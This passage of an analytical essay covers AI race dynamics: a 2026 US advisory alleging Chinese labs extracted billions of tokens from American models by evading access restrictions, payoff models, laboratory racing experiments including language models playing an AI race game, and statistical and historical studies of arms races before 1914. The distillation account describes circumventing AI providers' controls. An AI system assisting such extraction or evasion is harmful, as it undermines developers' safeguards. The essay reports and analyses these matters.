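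Chinese developers may also depend on American models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. Distillation is a common technique in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), alleges that the six firms extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) by evading American companies' restrictions. It calls distillation the core of their strategy.

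This is an accusation by one side in the race, and we cannot work out from the number of tokens how much of a Chinese model's ability came from American ones. Some of the dates are also doubtful. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. Still, if the agencies are even partly right, a ban on chip sales leaves the two countries' AI connected, because a developer can learn from a rival's model without owning the rival's hardware.

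The United States also depends on China, given the estimate that Chinese power rests on manufacturing. A lasting division would require both countries to find other suppliers, and so far American policy on chips has changed direction within a year or two. These reversals may make a split more likely than consistently restricting or allowing sales would. A Chinese firm that has seen approved shipments start and stop within months has good reason to buy from a domestic supplier even when American chips are available, much like the governments that expect a hegemon to change its terms.

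The hegemon wants foreigners to depend on its system, and Nvidia used some of the same logic when it argued that selling chips to China was good strategy. American export controls instead deny a rival the technology because its progress is itself a threat. A promise of fair terms would not settle that concern, since the United States would still be helping its competitor to advance.

### Whether division calms a race

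Separate systems protect against shared defects, because a flaw in one bloc's AI model would probably not disable the other's. This protection is weaker if one bloc trained its model on the other's outputs, because that model may have some of the same flaws.

Division can also make winning more important. In the RAND game, the winner of the race received 100 and the loser 20, and accelerating was worth 16 to either country. If trade raised the loser's payoff to 60 by giving it a larger share of the benefits, accelerating would be worth only 8. If a complete split left the loser with nothing, accelerating would be worth 20, and its shared cost would have to exceed 20 before mutual restraint could be an equilibrium. By the same arithmetic, distillation makes winning less valuable, but it also keeps the follower close behind, and close rivals put the most pressure on each other.

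The loss of visibility could matter more. Engineers who share suppliers, customers and conferences learn much about what their rivals are building. If a split lengthened the detection lag from six months to three years, pacing in the earlier model of two firms that can change speed would continue at a hazard of 9 per cent a year but collapse at 6 or 7 per cent. Division would therefore do the most harm where the danger was serious but not overwhelming.

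The Cold War offers little support for the idea that division calms a race. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies report, judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and that the gap might be widening. Yet some Soviet military equipment was as modern as the West's, because the country gave weapons priority. It also spent heavily on obtaining Western documents and hardware, and by Soviet estimates about 70 per cent of the items it targeted and acquired were under some form of export control. The report warned that its evidence was fragmentary. Hostility caused both the trade barriers and the arms race, so we cannot tell from this one case whether more trade would have slowed the build-up.

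Rivals can separate their supplies and still see what the other is doing. Two blocs could use different chips and models, which would limit shared failures. They could still exchange warnings of accidents or allow inspections, perhaps through talks like those the United States and China have held on AI. Such arrangements are harder to set up once the engineers on each side no longer know the other side's systems.

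## Laboratory experiments on racing

In a laboratory, experimenters can change one rule of a race and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with a historical race such as the Cold War, where we cannot see what would have happened if the blocs had traded more. But the players in these experiments are usually strangers competing for small sums, so we learn more about how people respond to rivals than about how strongly firms or states would respond.

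### An AI race with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each, but if they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

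Unsafe play had a cost only at the end, when the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

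Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble made no detectable difference.

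The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how the first players behaved. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64 per cent, but 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant.

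### What predicted the next choice

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the same data. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. For players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the full model). Such a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time. This pattern resembles the reaction term in Richardson's equations, except that players responded to a rival's latest move rather than to the size of an arsenal.

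Some of this association may run the other way. An aggressive player provokes the rival, whose response comes just before the aggressive player's next Unsafe move and so appears to have caused it. The preregistered statistical model allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that model the coefficient was only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.057).

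The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development has less support. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players did in the previous round. The following estimates come from adding up the coefficients of the full model.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
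| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just been cautious. Even then, the estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates link being behind to less risk-taking. In the simpler models, which ignore the previous round's combination of moves, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Because Unsafe moves put players ahead and positions were not assigned at random, the data cannot separate the effect of leading from players' existing tendency to take risks.

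### What the payoffs predict

The game's payoffs show how far people departed from theory. Fernández Domingos and Han first consider players who stick to one choice throughout. Over the expected nine rounds, with a maximum risk of p, a player can expect to earn:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Unsafe yields a higher payoff than Safe against a Safe rival if p is below about 0.515, and against an Unsafe rival if p is below about 0.921. So racing is the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, and safety is the only one when p is above 0.921. Between these values, either can last, as in the earlier models with coexisting equilibria.

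Both original versions, at 60 and 90 per cent, fall in the middle range, but they should produce different behaviour. At 60 per cent, Safe is the better choice only if a player is at least 68 per cent confident that the rival will play Safe, while at 90 per cent, 3 per cent confidence is enough. In the experiment, however, people played Unsafe equally often in both versions.

Real players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes a player who always chooses Safe easy to exploit. Even when the maximum setback risk is 90 per cent, a rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on faces a risk of only 10 per cent over nine rounds and wins by half a step. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these included, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. When the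 maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies open with Unsafe, while at 90 per cent the only equilibrium strategy opens with Safe and then copies the rival.

This still implies a sharp fall in Unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent, which did not happen. The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. It fits the data best when it assumes this tendency is very weak, so that a player who compares strategies switches to one earning 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time.

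The risk in this game is also private. A player who lets the rival win escapes the danger, whereas in Tan's model the follower suffers the same catastrophe as the leader. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain people.

### Leaders and followers in patent races

Experiments on patent races give better evidence about position, because some experimenters set who starts ahead. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 two-player races with 94 people. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. If both chose an effort above 0, each gained an extra point, to represent firms learning from each other's research. In most races, one player started two or four points ahead.

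Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. Tied players made the most effort, averaging about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that tied players make the most effort, that a follower two or more points behind gives up, and that the leader then slows down.

These followers eased off, while some followers in the AI race took more risks. This may be because catching up is more expensive in the patent race, where a follower pays for every effort and usually gets nothing back. In the AI race, Unsafe moves immediately earn more than Safe ones, and only a winner can suffer the setback, so a follower has little to lose by speeding up.

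Uncertainty may also keep followers in a race. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a patent race in which progress depended partly on luck. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. The results gave the underlying theory only limited support.

Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo in which evenly matched players were more likely than unequal ones to cooperate on research at the start, but stopped cooperating as they neared the finish line. The repeated RAND game yields a similar prediction for countries nearing AGI.

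### Weapons, secrecy and trade

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, studied 228 students in Australia who had nothing to gain from fighting. The students played in pairs for 13 rounds and earned money from lotteries. In each round but the last, each student could buy one "rocket" for A$1. They could also strike for A$1.50. A strike by the better-armed student wiped out the other's lottery earnings so far and 90 per cent of any later ones. A strike by the worse-armed student ruined only the striker, and a strike between equals ruined both. Students who cared only about money, and were sure that their rivals did too, would never have armed or struck.

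| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each side sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden from the other side | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| Rockets visible, one side starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
| As above, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

Among the students who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 per cent said they did so for security and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. But once a gap opened between visible arsenals, the side that was ahead usually struck. Such gaps opened in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. A built-in gap raised the share of pairs with a strike from 45 to 70 per cent, though the difference was only just significant.

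Secrecy made the students' game much more peaceful. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one side was ahead at some point, but neither side struck because neither knew who was ahead. Players who could see a rival's weakness knew when a strike would succeed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, secrecy undermines restraint because it delays the response to a breakaway. Whether openness calms a race therefore depends on what the information lets each side do.

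In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) studied how players used arms inspections to convey their intentions. Players could request an inspection of each other's arms, refuse one, or launch a surprise attack.

In the trade version, the two students could share A$7 each round if they agreed on how to split it, which was more than their lotteries could pay them together. They nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent. But they bought no fewer rockets, so trade did not stop the arms race. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money on strikes from the effect of repeatedly reaching an agreement.

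More destructive weapons can restrain people too. In *The Costs of Conflict*, people repeatedly chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from a conflict grew with the size of the arsenals than when it did not.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which makes it cheap to run many games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the AI race described above. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

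GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a much sharper response to risk than people showed.

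A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the prompt to describe a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

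Simulated players also make it easier to study larger groups. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models chose each round whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. Attacks ended 65 per cent of two-player games and 81 per cent of three-player games. If three players each attacked independently at the same rate as players in the two-player games, 79 per cent of games would end in an attack, so the rise does not show that a third player makes the others more aggressive.

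Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of group size.

Chupilkin's other changes had larger effects. When the two models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. When they could exchange public messages, only 42.5 per cent of games did, even though the messages were not binding. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found that deadlines also mattered in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline and none of those without one. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. However, each of Payne's games was a single crisis rather than a long race.

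### Why these games cannot produce rolling crises

These games cannot produce a series of crises. The setback in the AI race comes after the last round, a student who suffers a strike never recovers, and the first attack ends Chupilkin's game. Nobody can repair damage, and no outside institution can help. The groups are also too small to show how a move spreads through an industry, as it might if many firms had different thresholds for abandoning a safety test.

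These races also carry no risk of accidental disaster for everyone. The closest case is a strike between equally armed students, which ruins both, but one of them has to choose to strike. The experiments therefore moderately support the idea that rivals respond to each other's moves, at least in pairs. They do not test whether a shared danger would stop a race, or whether the racers could recover from one disaster before the next.

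## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Real rivals can go through repeated crises over decades, which is not possible in a laboratory race. Political scientists have studied two centuries of such rivalries to test whether disputes are more likely to become wars when the states involved are in an arms race. In this research, a militarised dispute is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers usually count it as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle.

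### A link that shrank

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. To identify the races, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, took its growth rate before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates. The product was supposed to be high only when both sides were arming quickly. But rates of 10 and 10 per cent multiply to 100, and so do rates of 50 and 2, so the score can also be high when only one side is arming quickly.

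Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured arms races and coded disputes differently and could not reproduce the result. Only 25 per cent of major-power disputes that followed a mutual build-up between 1816 and 1970 became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no arms race before them.

Much of the difference came from the two world wars, which supplied most of Wallace's supporting cases. Wallace had split them into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, even the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in August 1945, when the wider war was nearly over. A war with four countries on one side and three on the other can contribute twelve cases, though the countries did not make twelve independent decisions to fight. If, for illustration, 20 of Wallace's 23 wars after a race were parts of two large wars, counting each large war once would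 leave 5 wars after 10 races. That is still a high rate, but five wars are much weaker evidence than 23.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by pairing the rival measures of an arms race with the rival lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination. The table compares one of these combinations, Diehl's measure applied to a longer list of disputes, with Wallace's figures and one version of Diehl's.

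| Analysis | Became war after a race | Became war without a race | Wars with no race before them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

Diehl and Sample found nearly the same rate of war after an arms race. Diehl counted only 13 races, 3 of them followed by war, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent, so this result is not strong evidence that races are harmless. Sample found a war rate of 26 per cent with a race and 8 per cent without one. If races and wars were unrelated, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000.

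That calculation treats every dispute as independent, so the world wars could still distort the result. But when Sample removed the controversial world war pairs, the results changed little, and not in the direction critics had assumed. The most defensible reading of these early studies is a threefold difference in the risk of war, far smaller than Wallace's estimate.

### Which disputes and which period

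States in arms races may also have more to fight about. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, therefore controlled for the issue in dispute, earlier disputes, the balance of power and the burden of defence spending on each economy. Mutual build-ups were still strongly associated with war.

However, the link between build-ups and war does not hold for all states or periods. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the analysis from major states to all states. Build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major states and between two minor ones, but not when a major state faced a minor one. The pattern among major states disappeared after the Second World War. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all conditions.

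This exception matters for any race between today's great powers. Nuclear weapons might explain it, since they make a war between major states far more destructive. But major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that even a real effect of arms races would be hard to detect.

### Races that never led to a dispute

All these studies begin with a dispute, so they leave out any race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals are racing and another 100 are not. The racing pairs quarrel only over the most serious matters, so they have 10 disputes, of which 4 become wars. The others have 40 disputes, of which 8 become wars. A study of disputes would find that racing doubles the risk of escalation, from 20 to 40 per cent, even though the racing pairs fought half as many wars.

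Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying races without regard to whether a dispute followed. They studied pairs of states that historians regarded as strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals that did not, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if racing deterred conflict. This is better evidence than Sample's against the idea that arms races generally keep the peace, because the data could include races that prevented disputes.

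Even so, most wars began without a race. Gibler and colleagues found that races came before only 13 of 79 wars, and that 25 of 174 rivalries had a race before a war. Since those 25 rivalries share 13 wars, the larger wars are evidently still counted several times.

Many wars have no arms race before them, which is consistent with theory. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* models conflict as a series of moves and proves that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, or for peace. In some circumstances the absence of a race can bring on violence, and a country that unilaterally stops preparing may be the one that gains the military advantage and starts the war. The paper also concludes that empirical research is likely to be biased in favour of deterrence. However, studies that start from disputes, as the early ones did, can miss cases where deterrence worked. The direction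 of the bias therefore depends on which cases a study leaves out.

### Whether the race or the rivalry is to blame

States also arm because they expect to fight. Suppose that 100 pairs of states are hostile and 900 are calm. Half of the hostile pairs race, as do 5 per cent of the calm pairs. Whether or not they race, 20 per cent of the hostile pairs and 2 per cent of the calm pairs go to war. About 11 per cent of the pairs that race then go to war, compared with 3 per cent of those that do not. Racing causes none of this gap, which is as large as Sample's.

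Controls for past disputes and territory help, but a government often knows things about its rival that no dataset records. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* starts from the puzzle that racing is expensive, so states should prefer to settle a disagreement before a race begins. It argues that states race when they are uncertain about each other, and use the race to reveal information. Races were most likely when states had something important to compete over, which also gives them more reason to fight.

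Gibler and colleagues tried to correct for hidden hostility by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. Arms races remained associated with both. This correction can work only if the model's assumptions about that hostility are right.

In *Just Part of the Game?*, Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) studied arms races in the context of each rivalry's history from 1816 to 2000. They found that races made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, those with many earlier disputes. This could mean that a race is most dangerous when earlier crises have eroded trust and left few easy compromises. It could also mean that the most hostile pairs have the most disputes, races and wars. Sample (2012) disputed that rivalry was decisive, after using three different measures of rivalry and finding that build-ups had a substantial effect among both rivals and non-rivals.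 But differences in hostility within each group could also explain that result.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to stop arguing over whether arms races and war are associated and find out whether the association is direct, indirect or spurious. It is still not clear which it is.

### Military spending since 1948

The newest large study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), suggests the opposite. It followed 161 countries over 75 years and compared each country with itself at other times, counting any armed conflict, including civil wars, with at least 25 battle deaths a year. When a country raised its military spending, conflict became no more likely in the next few years. A 12 per cent rise, about the typical yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. That is a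 fall of only about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years.

Civil conflicts accounted for this result, and wars between states showed no detectable change. A 12 per cent rise was associated with 3.6 per cent less conflict for democracies but 0.84 per cent more for autocracies, perhaps because autocracies more often arm to attack.

Benmelech and Monteiro also examined pairs of countries, as the older studies did. They found no statistically significant effect on direct fighting between the two. When they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the yearly chance of conflict, from an average of 2 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

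This does not refute Gibler and colleagues, because combined spending cannot show whether two countries are racing. If one country spends 90 and the other 10, the total rises by 9 per cent when the larger country alone raises its spending by 10 per cent, and also when both raise theirs by 9 per cent. The main analysis also has at most 61 conflicts and covers only pairs that fought at least once, so it leaves out any pair that armed heavily but always avoided conflict. An appendix reports results for all pairs.

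Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect is, if anything, more peaceful than their estimates, since governments that expect war spend more beforehand. But the estimates may also be biased in the opposite direction. If governments spend most at the height of a confrontation that later fades, calm years will follow high spending even if the spending deterred nobody. They control for conflict in the previous year, but that measure excludes confrontations with fewer than 25 deaths.

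Even if a military build-up deters some conflicts, it might save few lives. When the participants in a conflict had spent 12 per cent more on their militaries, about 1.8 per cent more people died in battle each year. If the same build-up made conflict 2 per cent rarer, the two effects would almost cancel out.

### What counts as no war

The studies provide much less evidence on whether a race settles, because every case in the tables of Wallace, Diehl and Sample is already a crisis. Two rivals that came close to war ten times in ten years and stopped short each time would appear as ten disputes without a war. Their record would count as peaceful as possible by this measure, even though it might well be one of repeated crises.

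Sample's 1997 analysis found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as races without escalation were between countries that were at war with each other within five years, so the label "without escalation" can be misleading. To estimate how much racing contributed to these wars, we would need to know what share of non-racing pairs were also at war within five years.

Gibler and colleagues' data include years without disputes, which is an improvement, but the outcomes they record are still disputes and wars. Two rivals that go twenty years without a dispute may have reached a stable equilibrium, but they may equally be rebuilding for the next confrontation or may not yet have been tested.

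### A study of quiet periods

To distinguish rolling crises from a stable equilibrium, a study would start with a list of rival pairs and follow each pair from the end of one crisis to the start of the next. It would record the dates of each crisis and how long the rivals took to recover from it, for example by sending troops home and restoring diplomatic relations. If new crises usually began before the rivals had recovered, the pair would have rolling crises even without a war. If crises were rare and the rivals' arms levels returned to their earlier path after an outside disturbance, the pair would look like it was in a stable equilibrium.

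A long quiet period does not by itself show that a pair of states has become safer. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) studies the intervals between conflicts, counting wars and lesser disputes together. If such intervals follow a power law, the hazard rate of a new conflict is half as high after twenty quiet years as after ten. Such a decline can occur even if each pair's risk stays constant. Suppose that half of all pairs have a 20 per cent chance of a crisis each year and half have a 2 per cent chance. The average chance is 11 per cent at first, but only 4 per cent among pairs still quiet after ten years, because most of the dangerous pairs have already had a crisis. Researchers would therefore need to compare the years when a pair was racing with the years when the same pair was not.

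There have probably been enough crises, though not enough wars, to test whether racing makes them more likely. If racing doubles the hazard rate of a new crisis and rivals race half the time, a study needs about 65 independent crises to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If rivals race a tenth of the time, it needs about 180. One of Sample's lists contains 257 disputes, although some belong to the same wider confrontation and researchers should group those together.

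The data for identifying races have also improved. According to ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*, the Global Military Spending Dataset addresses the gaps and inconsistencies that make older spending figures hard to combine. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) tracks when states adopted 31 technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers could use those dates to see whether one rival's adoption of a technology led the other to adopt it sooner, which is closer to a technology race than rising budgets on both sides.

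Expectations of war would remain the hardest problem. One approach is to look for build-ups that began for reasons outside the pair, such as a threat from a third country. If India armed because of China and Pakistan responded, the start of the race would not simply reflect a worsening quarrel between India and Pakistan. The method would fail if China's threat also changed Pakistan's chances in a war, as it easily might. Researchers would need many such cases, with different third countries, to separate the effect of the race from the effect of whatever started it.

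## Naval, land and nuclear arms races compared

Datasets on many races record when states armed and fought, but seldom show what a government knew about its rivals or what it hoped to gain by moving first. Historians have files that show this for a few races, including four that ended very differently: the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914, the army race in continental Europe in the same years, the naval competition that the Washington Treaty regulated from 1922, and the nuclear race. This section compares how fast the rivals in each race responded, what held them back, how well they could observe each other, and whether striking or mobilising first gave them an advantage.

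### Battleships before 1914

Germany began its build-up with naval laws in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, notes that other threats, such as France and Russia, drove British building until well after 1906. By then both countries were turning to dreadnoughts, named after a British ship of 1906 that carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. Germany planned three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. Britain suspected that German yards were secretly working faster than that, and ordered eight under its 1909 programme.

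Britain and Germany each answered the other's naval plans within a year or two, and a ship took two or three years to build. The result depended on money. Britain could tax income and wealth, whereas the German central government could tax only consumption until 1913 and borrowed the money for half of its dreadnoughts, according to the survey of pre-war armaments in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Germany also had a large army to pay for, and its shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911 as army spending rose. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total, short of Tirpitz's target of two-thirds. Both countries were still building, but Germany was no longer catching up.

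The race settled because one side could not afford to keep responding to the other, not because the two reached an agreement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, Britain refused, and the last serious talks failed in 1912.

Neither the British nor the German navy stood to gain much from a surprise attack. Britain planned to win by blockade, which works slowly, and the smaller German fleet could not hope to destroy the British one in a single attack. Both publics still feared a surprise attack on their anchored ships, because they knew how many ships the other side had but not what it intended to do with them.

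Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker concludes that it did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, although losing it fed a panic among German elites about national decline. The survey in 1914-1918-online gives the race a direct role in turning a European war into a world war, because it helped bring Britain in. On either account, the race had settled on terms that Germany found hard to accept. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that the whole fleet policy would prove futile, and in May 1914 his chief aide wrote that Britain's advantages forced Germany to stake everything on the offensive.

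### Armies before 1914

The army race began later and was still speeding up when war broke out. Between 1904 and 1911 the German army grew by only 1 per cent. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates the start of the race to 1910, when Russia, recovering from its defeat by Japan, reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. The political scientist Samuel Huntington would have called it a quantitative race: the powers competed mainly by training more men, and new weapons accounted for little of the extra spending. The figures below come from 1914-1918-online.

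| Country | Army spending, 1911 | Army spending, 1913 | Rise | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | £46.9m | £78.3m | 67% | Army laws of 1912 and 1913 |
| Austria-Hungary | £22.4m | £34.4m | 54% | Army laws of 1912 and 1914 |
| Russia | £58.1m | £75.8m | 30% | "Great Programme" of 1914 |
| France | £40.5m | £44.2m | 9% | Three-year service law of 1913 |

French spending rose least, but France increased its peacetime army by 43 per cent between 1911 and 1914 by keeping conscripts for three years instead of two.

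Crises led to laws expanding armies, and those laws contributed to further crises. Russia was too weak to resist when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, and the humiliation spurred its leaders to rearm. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and gained little from it, which suggested that its navy was a poor means of pressure. Germany then gave the army priority over the navy and passed the 1912 army law. The First Balkan War of 1912 strengthened Serbia, a Russian protégé on Austria-Hungary's border. Germany responded with a second, larger army law, and France responded to that law within months.

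The crises also came faster. More than two years passed between the first Moroccan crisis and the Bosnian crisis, and again between the Bosnian crisis and the second Moroccan one. The First Balkan War began a year after the second Moroccan crisis ended, and the assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914 came less than a year after the end of the Second Balkan War. By early 1913 the European powers had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than was normal in peacetime. These were rolling crises, because each began while governments were still carrying out the measures prompted by the previous one. They were also partly a cascade, because states that had rearmed after backing down once were readier to stand firm the next time.

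The armies watched each other closely through official papers, newspapers, attachés' reports and spies, according to *The Land Arms Race and World War I* (McTague 1998), a review of books by Stevenson and David Herrmann. They were better at counting each other's forces than at judging them. Herrmann found that officers everywhere relied on national stereotypes, such as the brilliant but disorganised French. They concluded from recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria that rapid attacks would win, and they overlooked the strength of the defence. Van Evera (1984) calls this belief the "cult of the offensive" and considers it a principal cause of the war.

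Good information about troop numbers made the land race more dangerous, because an army law takes months to pass and years to have its full effect. The German general staff could see that the French reforms would mature by 1916 and that by 1917 or 1918 new railways would bring Russian troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Germany could therefore tell from its rivals' plans when a war would become much harder to win. The general staff also knew that the French law had temporarily weakened the French army, which had filled two-thirds of its ranks with new conscripts. Germany's own 1913 law was largely in force by the spring of 1914.

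### Why 1914 and not 1887

The incentive to fight early follows from a simple comparison. Suppose that a government counts peace as no loss, war now as a loss of F, and war later, on worse terms, as a loss of S. If it puts the chance of a later war at p, it does better to fight now whenever

p > F/S

Suppose a government would lose 60 in a war now and 80 in a war three years from now. It does better to fight now if it thinks the later war is more than 75 per cent likely. The same formula applies to a government that fears a surprise attack tomorrow, with S as the loss from being struck first and F as the loss from a war in which it strikes first.

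Stevenson's third case shows that the fear of falling behind is not enough to start a war. Between 1887 and 1893, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia also passed army laws or enlarged their forces amid diplomatic crises. The German army budget doubled in about seven years, and Russia raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 to 610,000 men in a decade. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, advised attacking Russia in 1887 before it grew stronger, as he had advised attacking France in 1875, but Chancellor Otto von Bismarck overruled him both times. The race ended in a fairly stable balance at a higher level of armament.

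Both sides of the formula were different in 1887. Bismarck believed that rearmament could keep the peace, so for him p was low. F was high because French fortresses and doubts about a quick victory over Russia left Germany without a promising plan of attack. By 1914 Germany had such a plan, which was to invade France through Belgium before Russia was ready. That plan made speed more important once any power began to mobilise. If a 40-day Russian deployment became 30 per cent faster, it would take about 31 days, leaving Germany nine fewer days to defeat France.

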